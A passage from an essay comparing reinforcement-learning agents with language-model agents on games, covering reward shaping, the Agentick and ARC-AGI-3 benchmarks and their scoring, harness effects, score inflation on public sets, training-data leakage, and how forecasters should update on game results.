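Each state's Φ is added at one step and subtracted at the next. After discounting, the shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to −Φ(starting state), whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. In the key-and-door game, let Φ be 0.1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is +0.099 for picking up the key, −0.001 for each later step, and −0.1 for reaching the goal. The agent learns early that the key matters, but the discounted shaping rewards still add up to zero.

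Even this form gives the agent a hint about the key, just as the prompt "find the key first" would give a language agent the same kind of hint. In a fair comparison, both agents get the hint or neither does.

Finding good rewards also takes trial and error. Every penalty the Hamburg team tried, including a small one per step, made the agent avoid risk and stop progressing. The published time leaves out these attempts, as with discarded prompts.

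### Agentick: one protocol, unequal agents

Berseth's Agentick gives every agent the same tasks, maps and scoring, but offers each state in five forms: a character map, a description in sentences, a structured list, a picture and a set of number grids. The leading language models read the character map and a description of the task, while PPO saw only small grey pictures.

In one puzzle, the agent needs a gold key for a gold door and a red key for a red door. The character map labels each key and door with its colour, but in the grey picture the colours differ only in brightness. The pictures also show the grid at an angle, which can hide some squares.

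Some differences favoured PPO. It received the last four images, while the language models received only the current state and could write at most 100 tokens. PPO also had extra rewards and 296 million steps of practice, divided among its 148 separate policies, while the language models had neither.

PPO solved more episodes than GPT-5 mini at the easiest setting (61% against 49%) but fewer at the hardest (10% against 19%). More of the same training probably wouldn't have helped PPO much, since its average success rate rose by less than 2 percentage points over the last 500,000 steps, but a different algorithm or input might have.

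Small changes to the language agents' side of the interface also mattered. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.228 with the character map and 0.181 with sentences. Training could replace part of the harness, such as a prompt that asked for reasoning. Before training, the same model scored 0.023 without that prompt. After training on 250,000 moves by expert programs, it scored 0.447 without the prompt and 0.444 with it.

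That was the highest overall score in the test, ahead of GPT-5 mini and PPO. But the training moves came from programs that Berseth had written for all 37 tasks with the help of coding agents and a route-finding library. An engineer would first need such a program for their own problem, and might then use it directly instead of training a model on its moves.

Berseth states that the agents were not "compute-, supervision-, or modality-matched", so the results show how particular set-ups perform on common tasks, not whether language models or RL are better in general. A useful and easy addition would be to train PPO agents on the number grids Agentick already produces, so that they wouldn't need to learn to interpret images. If PPO's score rose sharply, this would show that image input had been limiting it.

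### Choosing what to hold equal

A comparison can use the same interface for every agent, the best available interface for each agent, or every agent on every interface. Invented scores show how much depends on the choice:

| | Screen and buttons | Text and commands |
|---|---|---|
| Language agent | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| RL agent | 0.60 | 0.90 |

A paper reports that the language agent wins, 0.80 to 0.60, when it gets text and the RL agent gets the screen. If each agent gets its best interface, the RL agent wins, 0.90 to 0.80. If both agents get only the screen, the RL agent wins by a very large margin.

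Testing every agent through the same interface measures how well each one handles that form of the game, which can suit one agent and handicap another. This also applies to human players. In *EviCraft* (2026), a Minecraft test, volunteers used a web version of the agent's operations and saw a 3D picture instead of the agent's structured data. They read a guide to the interface but had no practice run, so their results partly reflect unfamiliar controls.

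Giving each agent its best interface suits engineers, who want the strongest complete system and can choose the tools. But the result depends on how hard each team worked, and researchers can't tell from it whether the model or the harness is responsible for the performance.

The researcher can answer the question with the full table. In the invented example, text and commands add 0.75 to the language agent's score and 0.30 to the RL agent's. The 0.45 difference would explain the language agent's apparent win in the first comparison. Producing such a table takes a lot of compute, because the RL agent has to train again for each interface. A harness with four removable parts has 16 versions to test.

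*PokéChamp* (2025) presents a Pokémon battle agent in which a language model proposes moves and judges positions while a program searches ahead. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, it won 64% of its battles against the strongest earlier language agent, which used the much larger GPT-4o, so the better harness more than made up for the weaker model.

But a harness's effect on one model may not carry over to another. Park and colleagues found that longer workflows, with steps such as reflection and planning, helped commercial models but did little for open-weight ones. A forecast that adds one model's gain from a harness to another model's score could therefore be badly wrong.

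### Reporting the human work

Zhu and colleagues report that GITM learned in two days on a single computer without a GPU, compared with 17 GPU-days for DreamerV3 and 6,480 for VPT. The two days leave out GPT-3.5's pretraining and the time people spent writing GITM's scripts. VPT's and DreamerV3's figures leave out the work of designing those agents too. A fair report would list the help on both sides under the same headings, as here with examples from the Pokémon race:

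| Kind of help | Language agents | RL agent |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | map of walkable squares from game memory | exact coordinates and location |
| Acting | path-finder, fixed button sequences for battle menus | several small networks joined together |
| Knowing what to do next | guidebook, a prompt for each phase | milestone list and milestone rewards |
| Human trial and error | revised prompts and tools | revised rewards and settings |

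Karten and colleagues describe each language agent's harness by its input, tools, memory, feedback and any further training. These categories make harnesses easier to compare, but they don't cover rewards or hours of human work. A report could add those hours, how many prompts, reward functions and settings the developers tried, and how many environment steps those trials used. It should also state whether the developers could play the test game while they were building the agent. A prompt about the first gym is useful in only one game, unlike a path-finder that works on any grid.

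Hours of human work will become a weaker measure of the help an agent receives as language models write more of that help. Heatz's language model wrote both the sub-goals and the programs, so counting human hours would miss much of the engineering. Tools that a model builds within the sample budget are part of its performance. But if it builds them beforehand, with unlimited attempts at the same game, those attempts are practice, and the report should count their environment steps.

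## ARC-AGI-3: unseen games scored by number of actions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, keeps most of the games in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark secret so that developers can't tune a prompt or a reward to them. Neither people nor machines get instructions, and every action counts against their score, including those used to work out the rules. The benchmark is probably the closest thing to a controlled test of the two kinds of agent. In 2025 a small network trained by reinforcement learning won the first contest on these games, and by November 2026 a language agent had a perfect score.

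### The games and their human testers

A game shows a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell, with no time limit on a move. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned so far. The prompt for language models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and then explains only how to reply.

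According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers build games using only notions such as objects, simple geometry, basic physics and things that act on purpose. They ban letters, numbers and pictures of real objects, so the drawing of a key that helped Dubey and colleagues' players could not appear. They consider two games too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also reject levels that random play wins more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for first levels, which can be easier. Random play beats the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

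ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses a semi-private set of 55 to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps another 55 fully private for its contest. The private games are harder than the public ones.

About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, with one attempt each. A game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people finished each one, though a typical person might not. The figures for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten testers finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest.

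### How the score works

The score has the name Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each level l that an agent completes, the formula in the benchmark's paper is

Sₗ = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. ARC Prize sets h to the upper median of the action counts of testers who completed the level, which is the third lowest of four or five. Thinking and running code don't count as actions. Levels that the agent doesn't complete score 0.

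Later levels count for more, because level l has weight l. The score for a game with n levels is the smaller of two numbers:

(1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

(sum of the weights of completed levels) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

The second number is the environment cap. It stops very efficient play on the early levels from making up for levels the agent never finished. The total score is the average over all games.

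The published rules differ on the maximum score for a level. The paper caps the ratio before squaring it, which allows a score of up to 1.32, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the maximum at 1.15. The invented example below uses 1.15.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
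| 3 | 30 | 25 | 1.15 (1.44 before the cap) | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | stopped at 250 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | not reached | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 21, so the game score is 7.51 ÷ 21, or 35.8%. With the paper's cap, it would be 38.2%. The environment cap is 10 ÷ 21, or 47.6%, and has no effect here. If the agent had earned 1.15 on all four levels, the average would have been 54.8% and the environment cap would have reduced it to 47.6%.

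The agent stopped on level 5 because ARC Prize ends its own runs of commercial models when they use five times the median number of human actions on a level. ARC Prize set this limit because long runs cost too much, and it considers the effect on scores negligible, since finishing a level at exactly the limit earns only 4% for that level. The effect is small for the level where the agent stops, but the agent also loses every later level. Playing level 6 as well as a person would have added 29 points.

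A score of 100% means consistently playing at the pace of the median finisher, which many testers couldn't do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

Squaring penalizes slow agents heavily, so an agent that needs ten times as many actions as people gets 1%. A forum user, momom2, objected that because of the squaring and the heavy weights on hard levels, the metric is mostly informative near human performance. That was a fair criticism in the first months, when a model that finished many levels slowly and one that hardly finished any could both score well under 1%.

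### The small network that won the preview

ARC Prize tried out the format in the summer of 2025 with three public games and three hidden ones. It received 12 entries and ran eight of them on the hidden games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists these results:

| Entry | Method | Levels | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | small network, trained during play | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
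| Blind Squirrel | map of visited screens and a small network | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | map of visited screens | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | random play with rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | language model with a special-purpose programming language | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | language model and random play | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
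| Tomas Engine | language model, crashed often | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

Tufa Labs' StochasticGoose is close to a from-scratch RL agent, although it learns without waiting for rewards from the game. The agent can click on any of the grid's 4,096 cells, but in most games nearly all of them do nothing. A network with four convolutional layers predicts which actions will change the screen. The agent favours those actions and learns from whether the screen changes. In the game vc33, it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it found what was clickable. It had no model of the goal, so it tried actions likely to change the screen until some combination happened to finish the level.

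This was a good strategy under the preview's rules. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that the organisers ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. Agents could take up to 96,000 steps in each game. StochasticGoose used about 14,000 actions per level completed.

Ranking the agents by score would have changed their order. Fluxonian completed 5 levels to Blind Squirrel's 13 but scored higher, and would have come second. Tomas Engine completed only one level, in 79 actions, and outscored an agent that had completed 11. With only three hidden games, these gaps could partly be due to luck.

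Under the 2026 rules, the winning strategy would score almost nothing. People need fewer than five actions for the first level of vc33. An agent that starts with 350 useless clicks would score less than (5 ÷ 350)², or about 0.02%, on that level, and in ARC Prize's own runs it would have to stop before its 25th click. Random play scored 0.0000 in *Explore Before You Solve* (2026), a small study on the 25 public games.

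The stricter score is only one reason. ARC Prize concluded that some preview games were too easy to solve by random search, and designed the later ones to resist it, so StochasticGoose would probably have finished far fewer levels in the new games even with unlimited actions.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Language models were no better at first. When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly.

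| Release in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns differ in what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one figure for each model without naming the harness, including 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The standard-harness scores from October on come from Faisal's (2026) *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results the organisers released on December 4. The adapter label for Fable 5.2 is inferred from the gap between its two figures.

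Only the leading models made this jump. In the same list, Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September, a DeepSeek model 5.81% in October and Inkling 2 Small 2.55% in November.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares action counts directly. With the adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised the organisers, who had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even once they could finish the games. They now describe a nearly binary pattern in which models either don't understand a game and make no progress, or understand it and play about as efficiently as a person.

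Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It wrote down object positions, the rules it had found and its unfinished plans in its own shorthand. One entry, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is an ordered plan for moving two coloured parts of a machine.

Astra saved on actions but cost much more per game than a human tester. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while a human tester cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

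### What the model keeps between moves

The dispute over these scores began with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that could finish a whole Pokémon game but scored 7.8% on simple-looking puzzles. OpenAI's researchers looked at the records of play and attributed the low score to the harness.

Models like GPT-5.6 Sol write private reasoning before each reply. ARC Prize's standard harness deleted that reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and short notes but not the thinking behind them. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its private reasoning and a process called compaction summarised the old parts of the record instead of deleting them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

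OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, and that the fair settings are the ones the company uses when it trains and sells the model. ARC Prize replied that it tests every model the same way, without provider-specific settings. According to the news site The Decoder, another point of dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it did, the models were not all tested under equal conditions.

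ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The provider adapter keeps the model's private reasoning, which the organisers themselves can't read, and uses compaction. Astra's results at each reasoning setting show how much this matters:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
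| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the adapter. Without the adapter, a model with no private reasoning did twice as well as one with a little, perhaps because it reasoned in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust harnesses in general. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on games the researchers hadn't seen. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that such scores reflect the people who designed the harness. This argument doesn't apply to the adapter, which contains nothing about the games and is the same memory system that OpenAI's customers use for other work. ARC Prize also argued that a shared, minimal interface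 makes companies comparable, and that argument still applies.

The adapter is probably the more appropriate condition for a comparison with people, because the testers in San Francisco remembered why they had made their last move. Erasing a person's reasoning after every action would not be a reasonable way to measure how well they learn a game.

The harness explains only part of the progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixes two set-ups. In the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, a larger gain than the 37 points the adapter added.

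### Scores on the public games

Many impressive ARC-AGI-3 results come from the 25 public games, where they are much weaker evidence. GPT-5.6 has at least five scores on the same 25 games:

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's harness | 85.1% |
| Schema, a harness from Impossible Research | 95.35% |
| ARC-AGI-Arcade | 100% |

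In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the model writes a program that simulates the game and keeps what it has learned in a memory system. In Schema, the model similarly writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and plans its moves inside it.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) disclose how they got Schema's score in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. GPT-5.6 Sol first played every game at one reasoning setting. If it scored below 80 on a game, they ran that game again at the maximum setting and kept the higher score. For their best result, 98.98%, they used Claude Opus 4.8 for the first runs and Claude Fable 5 for the reruns.

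Like reporting only an agent's best run, this rule raises the score without improving the agent. Suppose an agent scores 100 on a game half the time and 40 the other half, for an average of 70. Under the rerun rule, it keeps the 100 in half the cases and tries again in the other half, averaging 70 on those retries, so its overall average rises to 85. The rule also depends on the first run's score, which a player new to the game would not have. The second model may well have been stronger, but the headline number doesn't separate that improvement from the effect of the rule.

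The ARC-AGI-Arcade result is even harder to interpret. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) presents a system in which agents learn from one another. A weaker model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 96.42% after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the games. This shows that a cheap model can follow a good guide, but it doesn't measure how well the model explores an unknown game, because the manuals leaked information about the games.

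ARC Prize never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. The public games are also easier than the private ones. In ARC Prize's runs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

### Contest entries on a single GPU

The 2026 contest ran on the secret games under much tighter limits. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which describes one of the entries, an agent had nine hours for the whole set of games, on one GPU with no internet connection. Entrants therefore couldn't use GPT-6 or Claude and needed models they could download. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $700,000 to the first entry to score 100%, and nobody won it.

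Tufa Labs, whose small network had won the preview, won the first interim prize in June with a language agent called The Duck. The agent uses Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small open-weight model. Its harness turns the game state into variables in a Python session, and the model repeatedly reasons, writes and runs code, takes an action and looks at the result. The model can choose to view the board as an image, as a grid of characters or through a tool that zooms in on regions. The harness deletes the oldest messages so that play can continue indefinitely. ARC Prize adds that hand-made tools made the agent worse, and that the team credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images.

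The second and third entries showed pictures of the board to another open model, Gemma-4-31B, which replied with its next actions. The second entry's harness had a hand-written version of what StochasticGoose learned, so if clicking on a type of object never changes anything, the harness stops clicking on that type for the rest of the level. The third could generate several candidate moves and choose between them, but its best run had this feature switched off. Its developer also found that results on the public games predicted the hidden score poorly.

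Tufa Labs finished first in the final ranking in December with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Under the same limits, Sarbloh, the entry described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, scored 16.53%.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, which isn't directly comparable with the winner's final score. The agent runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed to fit on the GPU. It tests guesses about the rules a few actions at a time. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which remain available when the model's context fills up.

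The agent's weights were not trained on the test games, and it had no learned policy for exploring. It stored everything it learned about a game as text in its context or files, whereas StochasticGoose stored everything it learned in its weights.

Frieder still used reinforcement learning, but only before the test. He used records of the system's own play to train the language model further, and one submitted version switched to the resulting weights after six of its nine hours. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

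Contest entries like these are built only for ARC-AGI-3. They show what a small budget can achieve on unknown games in a known format, which is more than public-set scores show but less than a general model's score would.

### Practice on similar games

Keeping the games secret doesn't stop a company from training a model on thousands of similar ones. The organisers believe this happened, deliberately or not, with the older puzzles, whose colour code Gemini had learned. To guard against it, they rely on private games that differ in kind from the public ones, but the format has been public since 2025.

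The suspicion became more specific when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. The Decoder reports that Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

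Ning thinks this pattern fits a model trained on data from the genre, but Witness can't show what Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning, and that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty at all. The two puzzles are too few to decide between these readings.

Some evidence from outside the benchmark suggests that the gains are partly general. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training cutoff. But this was a single demonstration, and the model's training data may have covered the first game in the series.

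### Whether counting actions is neutral

ARC-AGI-3's score penalizes agents only for actions taken in the game, not for pretraining, thinking, writing code or practising inside a simulation.

An RL agent trained from scratch scores almost nothing under this rule. Suppose people who meet the key-and-door game without instructions need 20 actions. With its 300,000 steps, the RL agent would score (20 ÷ 300,000)², or about four billionths of a point, and ARC Prize would have stopped it after 100 actions. Once trained, the same agent finishes in 11 steps, fewer than people needed, but the score doesn't reflect this because it covers only the first encounter.

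The organisers call this scoring an opinionated decision to express intelligence as one number, and argue that fewer actions also mean less data and less risk. Most people would call a robot a poor learner if it had to break 300 vases to learn to carry one. The scoring was also inspired by the work of Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, whose agent used no language model and learned Atari-style games about as fast as people did. The score therefore rules out agents that begin with few assumptions and make up for it with practice, but not every alternative to language agents.

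Scoring by number of actions would be a fair test of learning if all players began with the same useful knowledge. Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge as well as experience, but ARC-AGI-3's score has no term for prior knowledge. It relies on game design to make any knowledge beyond the basics useless.

Using unseen games prevents a model from relying on memorised walkthroughs, but it can still use what it knows about how to solve problems. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a maze solver, then a program for the combat rules, and then one that predicted where the patrols would go. Most of this is standard programming that the model had learned from text. The human testers had no code interpreter or notepad, and the organisers caution that these results reflect the model and its tools together.

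ARC-AGI-2, the organisers' other contest, gives some idea of what networks trained from scratch can do when the score doesn't count practice. Its puzzles are static, and entrants can train on public examples for as long as they like. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard in 2026. The winning score the year before was 24.03%.

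## What these comparisons tell a forecaster

Forecasters use results like these to estimate when AI systems will gain a new ability. They first have to decide what would count as having it, including how much practice and prior knowledge to allow and which interface the system may use. Some well-known forecasting questions included such criteria years ago, before language agents could finish a video game.

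### What forecasting questions allow

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has a widely cited question about when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. A single system has to meet several conditions, including a conversation test and a mathematics exam. It must also learn Montezuma's Revenge, a game of keys and ladders that Schulman and colleagues' PPO agent failed at, and explore all 24 rooms. It has to play "based on just visual inputs and standard controls" and learn from "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play". At the usual Atari rate, 100 hours is 5.4 million environment steps, about half as many as that PPO agent used.

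A language agent that had read a walkthrough during pretraining would probably qualify if the question is taken literally, because reading takes no hours of play and a route stored in the weights is not an input. A guide in the prompt is harder to defend, because it is text and the question allows only visual inputs. Someone could also object that an agent following a memorised route hasn't learned the game, but the question doesn't define "learn".

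The conditions limit leakage for the mathematics exam but not for the game. The system must do well on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, "having less than ten SAT exams as part of the training data", though it may train on other mathematics problems if they are arguably distinct. A current frontier model has almost certainly trained on more than ten SAT exams, so it could fail the exam condition even if it would do well without having seen them, yet meet the game condition with a memorised walkthrough.

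One game can also decide the date of the whole forecast. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a post about testing an early OpenAI computer-use agent, describes Metaculus's question about general AI as "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and attributes its staying open to Montezuma's Revenge. The Metaculus date for general AI is partly a forecast about one Atari game from 1984. Metaculus has a separate, stricter question about that game, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which sets a limit of 30 minutes, or 27,000 steps. At one point its 61 forecasters had a median date of January 2026.

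A 2016 survey of AI researchers included a milestone that limited prior knowledge. An AI had to beat human novices at half of all Atari games with "no game specific knowledge" and at most 20 minutes of practice. Twenty minutes is 18,000 steps, less than a fifth of the Atari 100k budget. The researchers gave the milestone an even chance of being reached within five years, but their answers to a different form of the question implied a 25% chance that it would take at least 20 years. The survey also left "human novice" undefined, which matters because most people improve a great deal in their first 20 minutes.

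Another milestone was to beat professional game testers at all Atari games, again without game-specific knowledge. In 2020 DeepMind announced Agent57, an RL agent that beat the human baseline on the 57 games researchers normally use. *Atari early*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, concluded that Agent57 probably used no game-specific knowledge "under likely meanings of this somewhat ambiguous term". It was also doubtful whether 57 games counted as "all", since there are hundreds of Atari games. The milestone required only that the task be feasible, which *Atari early* explains as meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it wanted to.

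The ambiguity of "no game specific knowledge" becomes serious with a language agent. The phrase could mean that the developers added none, in which case a pretrained model might qualify. It could also mean that the system has none from any source, which would disqualify every model trained on web text, whether or not it uses that knowledge.

| Question | Practice allowed | Rule on prior knowledge | Agent that has read a guide |
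|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | under 100 hours | none for the game | probably qualifies |
| Survey, half of Atari games | 20 minutes | no game-specific knowledge | fails on the stricter reading |
| Survey, all Atari games | no limit | no game-specific knowledge | fails on the stricter reading |

Two forecasters who agree completely about AI progress could therefore give very different dates for the same milestone.

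### How far a win should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether an agent can learn unfamiliar games quickly, and the agent passes a test. The forecaster can update by multiplying odds, where the odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(pass if capable) ÷ P(pass if incapable)

If a capable agent passes with probability 0.8 and an incapable one with probability 0.1, a pass multiplies the odds that the agent is capable by 8. A forecaster who began at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, now has odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.

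Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the solution leaked into the training data, and that a leak raises the incapable agent's chance of passing to 0.6. Its overall chance of passing is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. The factor falls to 0.8 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.3, and a forecaster who began at 20% should move only to 36%.

| Chance of a leak | Incapable agent passes | Factor for a pass | A forecast of 20% becomes |
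|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 8.0 | 67% |
| 10% | 0.15 | 5.3 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.35 | 2.3 | 36% |
| 100% | 0.60 | 1.3 | 25% |

Even a 10% chance of a leak reduces the factor by a third. The table assumes that a leak doesn't help the capable agent, but this assumption has little effect on the factor. If a leak raised that agent's chance to 0.95, the factor in the third row would be 2.5.

Checking for leaks recovers only part of the loss. In an earlier example, a model that had memorised a tenth of the possible answers still had a 35% chance of completing a ten-question quiz without showing it. If a model with a leak passes the quiz that often and a clean model always passes, a pass lowers the chance of a leak from 50% to 26%. The factor for passing the game then rises from 2.3 to 3.5, which is still less than half the factor from a test without leaks.

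Passing a second test adds less evidence than it seems to if the same web pages cover both tests. With an even chance that both solutions leaked, the incapable agent passes both with probability 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.185, and the capable one with probability 0.64. The two wins together multiply the odds that the agent is capable by 3.5, and the second win contributes a factor of only 1.5. Ten wins at famous games can therefore be weaker evidence than two or three at games that no one has written about.

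A possible leak weakens the evidence from a failure much less than the evidence from a success. Without a leak, a failure multiplies the odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or 0.22, which lowers the 20% forecast to 5%. With a 50% chance of a leak, the factor is 0.2 ÷ 0.65, or 0.31, and the forecast drops to 7%. An agent that fails even though it may have read the solution probably isn't capable. This applies only to the model tested, not to its successors.

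### Documented work and unfamiliar work

For many forecasts, an agent's capability should include what it knows from pretraining. For example, people have described in great detail how to prepare tax returns, configure standard servers and write routine legal letters. An agent that does this work well because it has read the manuals can still do the work, so subtracting its prior knowledge to make a fairer comparison with an RL agent would make a forecast about such work worse.

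Leakage can still distort this kind of forecast, because a model that has read a finished tax return may only be able to reproduce it, while a model that has read the tax rules can prepare a new one. A good test gives the agent new cases and lets it use everything it knows about the field. The prompt can also include the relevant manual, since an employee would have it too. But the weaker models that Phan and colleagues tested on text adventures gained little from hint booklets, so a forecaster can't assume a model will use documentation well.

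Scores on famous games are weak evidence of how well an agent will handle unfamiliar work, such as running a new kind of machine or diagnosing a process fault nobody has seen before. This is because it's hard to separate what the agent already knew about the game from what it worked out. Held-out environments and problems with no published answer provide better evidence.

Most jobs contain both kinds of work, and averaging an agent's success rates across them can mislead. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and an agent succeeds at each of the seven documented steps 90% of the time and at each of the three unfamiliar ones 30% of the time. Its average success rate per step is 72%, but its chance of finishing the whole project without help is 0.9⁷ × 0.3³, or about 1.3%. Raising the documented steps to 100% would lift this only to 2.7%, while raising the unfamiliar steps to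 60% would lift it to about 10%. A forecast for a whole job therefore often depends on the unfamiliar steps, which the comparisons measure worst.

### Problems with no published answer

Open mathematical problems are the best test of whether a model can succeed without leaked solutions, since it can't have read a proof that nobody had found. In November 2026, a research system from the company Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. The system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and had the proof by its third day (Linford, 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*). In the same month, according to Linford's *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026), physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of its model's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes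 the forces inside atomic nuclei.

In terms of the updating rule, the chance that a leaked solution explains such a result is close to zero. The models did have a great deal of other prior knowledge, because mathematicians publish their methods, partial results and failed approaches, and a model can learn all of these from text. Because the proofs answer new questions, they are strong evidence that pretrained models can go beyond what people have written, which Silver and Sutton doubted that learning from human data alone could achieve. They are weaker evidence about fields where little is written down, since mathematics is one of the best-documented fields.

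In mathematics, an agent can also test its ideas with a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. It can do this as often as needed with very little time or computation, much like an RL agent in a fast simulator. Most unfamiliar work doesn't allow so many attempts, since a technician, for example, can't try 10,000 repairs on a broken machine.

A forecaster also needs to know how many problems the model attempted. Suppose a strong system solves 10% of the open problems it tries and a weak one solves 0.1%. If each tries ten problems, the strong one has a 65% chance of solving at least one and the weak one has a 1% chance, so an announced proof favors the strong system by a factor of 65. If each tries 3,000, both will almost certainly solve at least one, so a forecaster can infer almost nothing from an announced proof about which system produced it. The share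 solved is still informative, because the strong system would solve about 300 problems and the weak one about 3.

For some forecasts, the low success rate doesn't matter much. An agent that proves three new theorems in 3,000 attempts is still useful, because a computer can pick out the correct proofs and the failures use only computing time. The same rate would be useless in a warehouse, where somebody has to clean up after each failure. So the forecaster should ask how often the agent succeeds, what the consequences of a failure are, and who notices it.

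### Two ways to misread a game result

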